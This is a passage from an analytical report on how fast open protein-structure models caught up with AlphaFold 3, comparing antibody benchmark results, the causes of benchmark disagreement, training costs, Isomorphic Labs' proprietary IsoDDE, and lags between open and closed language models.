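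OpenDDE succeeded on 64.0% of the 200 complexes, Protenix-v2 on 60.5%, ESMFold2 on 54.0% and AF3 on 53.5%. After correction for the number of comparisons, OpenDDE's lead over AF3 was clear (p = 0.006). Protenix-v2's lead was borderline (p = 0.049, where 0.05 is the customary limit), but its median DockQ was significantly higher than AF3's, at 0.52 against 0.39. The difference between OpenDDE and Protenix-v2 was not statistically significant. ESMFold2 succeeded on one more complex than AF3.

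A fourth comparison gave similar results for two of the models. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026), which introduces an add-on for open models, includes results without the add-on for 162 recent complexes, grouped into 155 clusters of similar interfaces. With five seeds, OpenDDE scored 11 points higher than AF3, and ESMFold2 scored about the same as AF3. Protenix scored slightly lower than AF3, but the results do not specify which version was tested, so it may not have been Protenix-v2.

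Success rates in per cent from the four comparisons:

| Model | FoldBench antibodies, vendor's run | 110 stricter complexes, vendor's run | 200 complexes, university test | 155 clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenDDE | 76.1 | 64.5 | 64.0 | 58.9 |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1 | 58.2 | 60.5 | 45.9 (version unclear) |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1 | 65.5 | 54.0 | 48.7 |
| AF3 | 47.9 (published) | 60.9 | 53.5 | 47.7 |

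OpenDDE is ahead of AF3 in every column. Protenix-v2 has one good independent result, and ESMFold2 is roughly level with AF3. If Protenix-v2's narrow result holds, the first open model to beat AF3 on antibodies in independent tests was released 23 months after AF3, or about 26 months after if only OpenDDE's result holds. These tests did not cover ligands, DNA or RNA, so neither figure applies to them.

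The university test does not quite meet the definition of matched conditions, because Ramon and colleagues tested each model at the size its developers released. OpenDDE also took 40 hours to produce its 10,000 structures, while AF3 took 10.8. A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing time could use the difference to run AF3 from more seeds, though going from five seeds to ten raised AF3's success rate by only 1.3 points.

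OpenDDE was also less sensitive to changes that should stop an antibody from binding. Ramon and colleagues took the 88 newest complexes and replaced between two and five of the amino acids most important to each interface. OpenDDE remained highly confident in 17% of the complexes with an altered antibody, compared with 9% for AF3 and 7% for Protenix-v2. Nobody has checked in the laboratory that these altered pairs fail to bind. Even so, the most accurate model in the table may not be the best for a company that screens thousands of designed antibodies and mainly wants to discard the ones that will not work.

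### Why the results differ from the developers'

Independent tests and the developers' own tests roughly agree on protein pairs. The MIT team found AF3 only slightly ahead of Boltz-1, and FoldBench shows a similarly small gap. The results differ on ligands, where the MIT team found the two models level but AF3 scored ten points higher in FoldBench, and they differ most on antibodies. If a test set contains few antibodies, an average over all protein interfaces can hide a model's weakness on them.

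Even within a set of antibodies, the choice of targets affects how well a benchmark can rank models. Ramon and colleagues ran five models, including a faster version of ESMFold2, on 200 complexes. All five succeeded on 72 and all five failed on 49, so only the other 79 could help rank the models.

Scoring rules can shift a result by more than the gap between two models. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* reports a success rate for AF3 of 58.0% when every interface counts equally and 47.7% when every cluster does, from the same predictions. Counting differently from the published benchmark can therefore produce a large lead by itself. A similar difference may have affected Tamarind Bio's FoldBench comparison, since its scores for Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE are higher than the developers' own, which were about 65% and 70%. Ramon and colleagues reconstructed the same antibody set and measured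 60% for Protenix-v2, 65% for OpenDDE and 53% for AF3. The two models therefore led AF3 by about 7 and 12 points in that test, compared with 17 and 22 when the developers' scores are set against AF3's published score.

More seeds help some models much more than others. Yin and colleagues increased the share of AF3's antibody predictions rated medium or better from about 38% with one seed to 60% with 200. In the Stockholm test, generating 200 structures instead of one barely improved the top-ranked predictions of Boltz-1 and Chai-1. A comparison with few seeds therefore understates AF3's lead over those two models.

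Much of the benefit of extra candidates depends on ranking. The best of AF3's 200 structures in the Stockholm test had an average DockQ of 0.52, but the one it ranked first averaged only 0.37. Ranking can also change which model does better. On the 155 clusters, ESMFold2's candidates succeeded less often on average than AF3's (39.9% against 42.3%), yet its top-ranked structures did slightly better.

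Tests also differ in the inputs they use. Fromm and colleagues took Chai-1's alignments from a different server than the ones for AF3 and Boltz-1, which could have lowered Chai-1's accuracy. For antibodies, the way sequences are paired in an alignment seems to matter little. AF3 succeeded on 52.3% of complexes when Ramon and colleagues paired sequences across the whole complex, and on 52.2% when they paired them only within the antibody and within its target. Templates had a larger effect. Giving Protenix-v2 the target protein in the exact shape it takes when bound raised its high-quality predictions from 57 to 71 of the 200. Users would rarely have that structure in advance, so a test that supplies it would overstate the accuracy they can expect.

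The 2026 antibody models have the same training cut-off as AF3, so cut-offs explain little of the disagreement over them. Cut-offs matter more for Boltz-2, which was trained on later structures. *BioEmu2* (2026) therefore leaves Boltz-2 out of its comparisons, and it leaves out AF3 because of the licence. The paper also excludes structures deposited in the PDB by 30 September 2021 but released later. This removed six entries from FoldBench and 584 from Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that groups protein-ligand complexes by their similarity to the training data.

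## Why reproduction was quick, and how far the case generalises

Other groups copied AlphaFold 3 within months because its paper described how to build it and most of the materials were already public. Training a copy was also cheap by the standards of modern AI. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a successor that it says is much more accurate, but kept the method secret. Nobody has yet shown that an open model matches it.

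### Method, data and demand

Wohlwend and colleagues started Boltz-1 by rebuilding AF3 from the pseudocode in the AF3 paper's supplementary material, and then looked for improvements. The pseudocode was detailed enough for them to disagree with individual lines. In one layer, for example, it replaces the input with the output of two operations. Most deep networks add the output to the input, which makes training easier, and the MIT team changed the layer to do this. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, the project took four months, so the team probably started about two months after the AF3 paper came out.

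The experimental structures came from the PDB, where anyone can download them. Cleaning them was still one of the MIT team's biggest challenges, because thousands of biologists have deposited structures inconsistently over decades. The cleaned archive is also small for training such a network. ByteDance's *SeedFold* model, which used the MIT team's data software and AF3's cut-off, had about 180,000 experimental examples.

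Developers add an existing model's predicted structures to their training data, a practice called distillation. Google's terms forbid using AF3's predictions to train a similar model, but AlphaFold 2's predictions were available. The MIT team that built Boltz-1 took about 270,000 of them from OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, and drew half its examples from that set for the first 53,000 of 68,000 training steps. About 39% of Boltz-1's training examples were therefore AlphaFold 2's predictions. DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 2 made this possible. SeedFold's developers trained on 26 million predicted structures, most of which they generated themselves with AlphaFold 2's weights and OpenFold's code.

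The MIT team also lacked the predicted RNA and DNA structures that AF3's developers had. This may help explain why AF3's lead on DNA has lasted, even over Protenix-v1.

The effect of commercial demand is harder to judge. It probably explains why most of the later models came with commercial licences better than it explains how soon they came. MIT CSAIL writes that AF3's licence "kicked off a global race" to build a version that companies could use. *Open source protein models*, a consultant's blog post, lists Bristol Myers Squibb, Novo Nordisk, Bayer, Roche and UCB among the members of the OpenFold Consortium. Yet the consortium took 17 months to release its first preview, far longer than the MIT team, whose funders included the US National Science Foundation and a defence agency. The earliest copy came from Baidu, under a licence that excluded companies.

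### What a copy cost to train

Boltz-1 trained for 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 8.7 million examples. Wohlwend and colleagues report that AF3 trained for nearly 150,000 steps of 256, or about 38.4 million examples. AF3 therefore trained on about 4.4 times as many examples, close to their estimate that it took about four times as much computing time.

The Boltz-1 paper credits some of the saving in training to changes in the method, but it reports tests of those changes only on smaller networks. Much of the saving may come from stopping training earlier. In independent tests, Boltz-1 did worse than AlphaFold 3 on ligands and antibodies, so the saving may have made it somewhat less accurate.

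The number of training examples is only a rough guide to the compute used. The models are trained on pieces cut from larger complexes, and the compute needed for the most intensive operations grows with the cube of the piece's size. Boltz-1 was trained on pieces of 384 units for most of the run and 512 at the end. Those operations need (512/384)³, or about 2.4, times as much compute for a 512-unit piece as for a 384-unit one.

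OpenFold has the clearest dollar figures. The blog post *Post 30* reports that training it took 50,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s and would have cost $150,000 to $200,000 at cloud prices. Those hours amount to about 47 days on 44 A100s, the number *OpenProteinSet* describes for one OpenFold run. The OpenFold team used DeepMind's released weights to generate its predicted structures because repeating the whole procedure from scratch would have cost too much.

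Training an AF3-type model of about 500 million parameters can take 11 days on 128 chips, or roughly 34,000 chip-hours. At the same $3 to $4 an hour, that costs between $100,000 and $135,000. Failed experiments, salaries and data preparation would raise the total, probably to several times that amount. A well-funded university group could still afford that, and it is a trivial sum for Baidu or ByteDance.

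Large language models take far more compute to train. An A100 performs at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so OpenFold's 50,000 A100 hours come to at most 5.6 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese language model released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, at least 100 times as many.

Engineers had also learned to train these networks faster. A month before the AF3 paper, *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2024) cut the main stage of AlphaFold 2's training from seven days to ten hours, using 2,080 newer Nvidia chips.

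### AlphaFold 2's copies

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in December 2020 and published the paper and code in the summer of 2021. Two copies, OpenFold and Uni-Fold, followed roughly a year after AlphaFold 2, according to *Protein Structure Prediction until CASP15* (Elofsson, 2022).

Anyone could get predictions that year by running AlphaFold 2 itself, but DeepMind had kept the training code private, so the year measures how long outsiders waited for a version they could retrain. DeepMind had designed AlphaFold 2 for single proteins, but users got it to predict pairs by joining two chains with an artificial linker or by renumbering the amino acids. DeepMind could retrain the network, and it released a version for complexes in November 2021. By April 2022 it had an improved version that did slightly better than the users' tricks.

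OpenFold matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy. On 90 protein domains from the 2022 prediction contest, *OpenProteinSet* reports average scores of 73.8 out of 100 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2, each uncertain by about five points.

Boltz-1 came out with its training code 6.4 months after AF3, about half the comparable lag for AF2. The MIT team behind Boltz-1 could build on OpenFold, which earlier researchers had to create. But AF3's restrictions also gave people a stronger reason to hurry, and two cases are too few to tell how much each factor contributed.

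Elofsson also describes RoseTTAFold, a partial copy of AlphaFold 2 that another academic group based heavily on DeepMind's earlier, incomplete public description. It came out about seven months after that description, at the same time as the AlphaFold 2 paper. It was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 at first, though later versions seemed to rival it.

### Isomorphic Labs' unpublished successor

Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced its Drug Design Engine, IsoDDE, on 10 February 2026, five days after ByteDance released Protenix-v1. The company reports that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AF3 on the protein–ligand complexes in Runs N' Poses that least resemble the training data. It also reports that IsoDDE is better than physics-based simulations at estimating how strongly a drug binds its target, and that it finds binding sites from a protein's sequence alone.

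On a set of 334 difficult antibody targets, IsoDDE produced 2.3 times as many high-quality predictions (DockQ above 0.8) as AF3 and 19.8 times as many as Boltz-2. Even if IsoDDE succeeded on every target, Boltz-2 succeeded on only about 5%. The two ratios also imply that AF3 produced about 8.6 times as many high-quality predictions as Boltz-2, which is consistent with the large gaps that independent groups found between AF3 and Boltz-1 on antibodies.

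These are all the company's own results. Its 27-page technical report gives little idea of how IsoDDE works, and Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, told *Nature* that the company does not plan to reveal it. In the same article, Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads the OpenFold3 work, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" and added that outsiders know nothing of the details. Scientific American reprinted the article as *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

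OpenDDE is the most direct open attempt to match IsoDDE. Its developer, Aureka, is a small company based in California and Shanghai, according to pharmaphorum's *Aureka offers open-source AI module for drug discovery*. The project page, *OpenDDE-Preview* (2026), dates the release to 3 July 2026, 4.7 months after the IsoDDE announcement. Aureka calls the model's accuracy "IsoDDE-level".

There is little evidence that OpenDDE matches IsoDDE on antibodies. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) compares OpenDDE with AF3 and five open models on antibody benchmarks, and one of the comparisons scores each model's best candidate instead of its top-ranked one. Ramon and colleagues confirmed that OpenDDE beats AF3 on antibodies, but they did not test IsoDDE, which outsiders cannot run. According to Tamarind Bio's *Use OpenDDE Online*, Aureka does not claim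 to have optimised OpenDDE for placing ligands, and predicting binding strength is a future extension. So even if OpenDDE equals IsoDDE on antibodies, it has not matched IsoDDE's other capabilities.

Researchers disagree about whether public data would be enough. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that Isomorphic had tried hard to obtain drug companies' private structures, and that nobody outside the company knows how much those structures contributed. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-1 and Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because the Boltz team was still making gains with public data.

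The 2026 antibody models support Corso's view on antibodies. OpenDDE and Protenix-v2 outperformed AF3 with the same reported cut-off for experimental structures, so better methods and more predicted data can still improve results without newer experimental structures. There is no similar evidence for unfamiliar ligands, the part of IsoDDE that most impressed AlQuraishi. If IsoDDE's results on those ligands depended on private structures, others could not reproduce them from a published method alone.

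### How the language-model lag differs

AF3's lag is the time others took to reach one fixed target, while estimates for language models follow a moving one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and found that a publicly available closed model had first reached its score 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's developers released the weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day each day since.

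For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model must have the higher score, so this lag also depends on what counts as catching up. The lag varies by test too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity tasks in October 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones.

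Epoch AI's method, applied to co-folding, gives a very different figure from the 21 months between AF3 and Protenix-v1. If Protenix-v1 did match AF3, the gap would have been zero on 9 February 2026, because AF3 was still the best closed model with published results. It would have started growing again the next day, when IsoDDE was announced, and would be almost ten months by early December unless OpenDDE or another open model has caught up. Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, which would exclude IsoDDE and leave the gap at zero.

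Open language models stay within months of closed ones, even though companies seldom describe their closed models in anything like the detail of AF3's pseudocode. A short lag therefore doesn't always require a published method. But language-model developers have far more money, and users can query the closed models and study their answers. Nobody outside Isomorphic Labs and its partners can do that with IsoDDE.

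### What withholding the weights achieved

Withholding AF3's weights after publishing the method gave its developer months of exclusivity. Companies waited 6.4 months for Boltz-1, whose accuracy on protein pairs was close to AF3's. AF3's advantage on antibodies lasted nearly two years.

Open models may not match other scientific AI systems as quickly. Any collection of reproduction times leaves out the systems that nobody managed to copy. AF3 was also unusually easy to copy because it had a detailed description of its method, a public archive of data and an open predecessor. By the time an open model was reported to beat AF3, Isomorphic Labs already had a better system, IsoDDE, which remains proprietary. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding, partly to keep developing IsoDDE.

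Advocates of open science object mainly that outsiders cannot check such systems. The blog post *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* makes this objection about IsoDDE's results and argues that other companies may now feel freer to delay or refuse the release of their own models. The scientists who wrote to *Nature* about AF3 had made a similar complaint, even though that model came with pseudocode and a public server. Jaderberg answers that the IsoDDE report should "galvanize" other teams. Aureka's project suggests that it did, but it is hard for teams to tell whether they have matched a system that nobody can test.

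*Nature* defended its AF3 decision by arguing that journals should work with private companies so that their research is peer reviewed. IsoDDE gives that argument some support, because its report was released outside a journal with almost no description of the method, whereas the AF3 paper was peer reviewed and described a method that others could rebuild. If *Nature* had insisted on the code in 2024, the companies might have published less, or they might have given way, as they partly did within days of the scientists' letter.

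Withholding AF3's weights could not have improved biosecurity much, because the published pseudocode let others produce unrestricted weights within months. A developer who believed such a model was dangerous would have had to withhold the method as well. Isomorphic Labs has now withheld IsoDDE's method, but did not mention biosecurity in its announcement.
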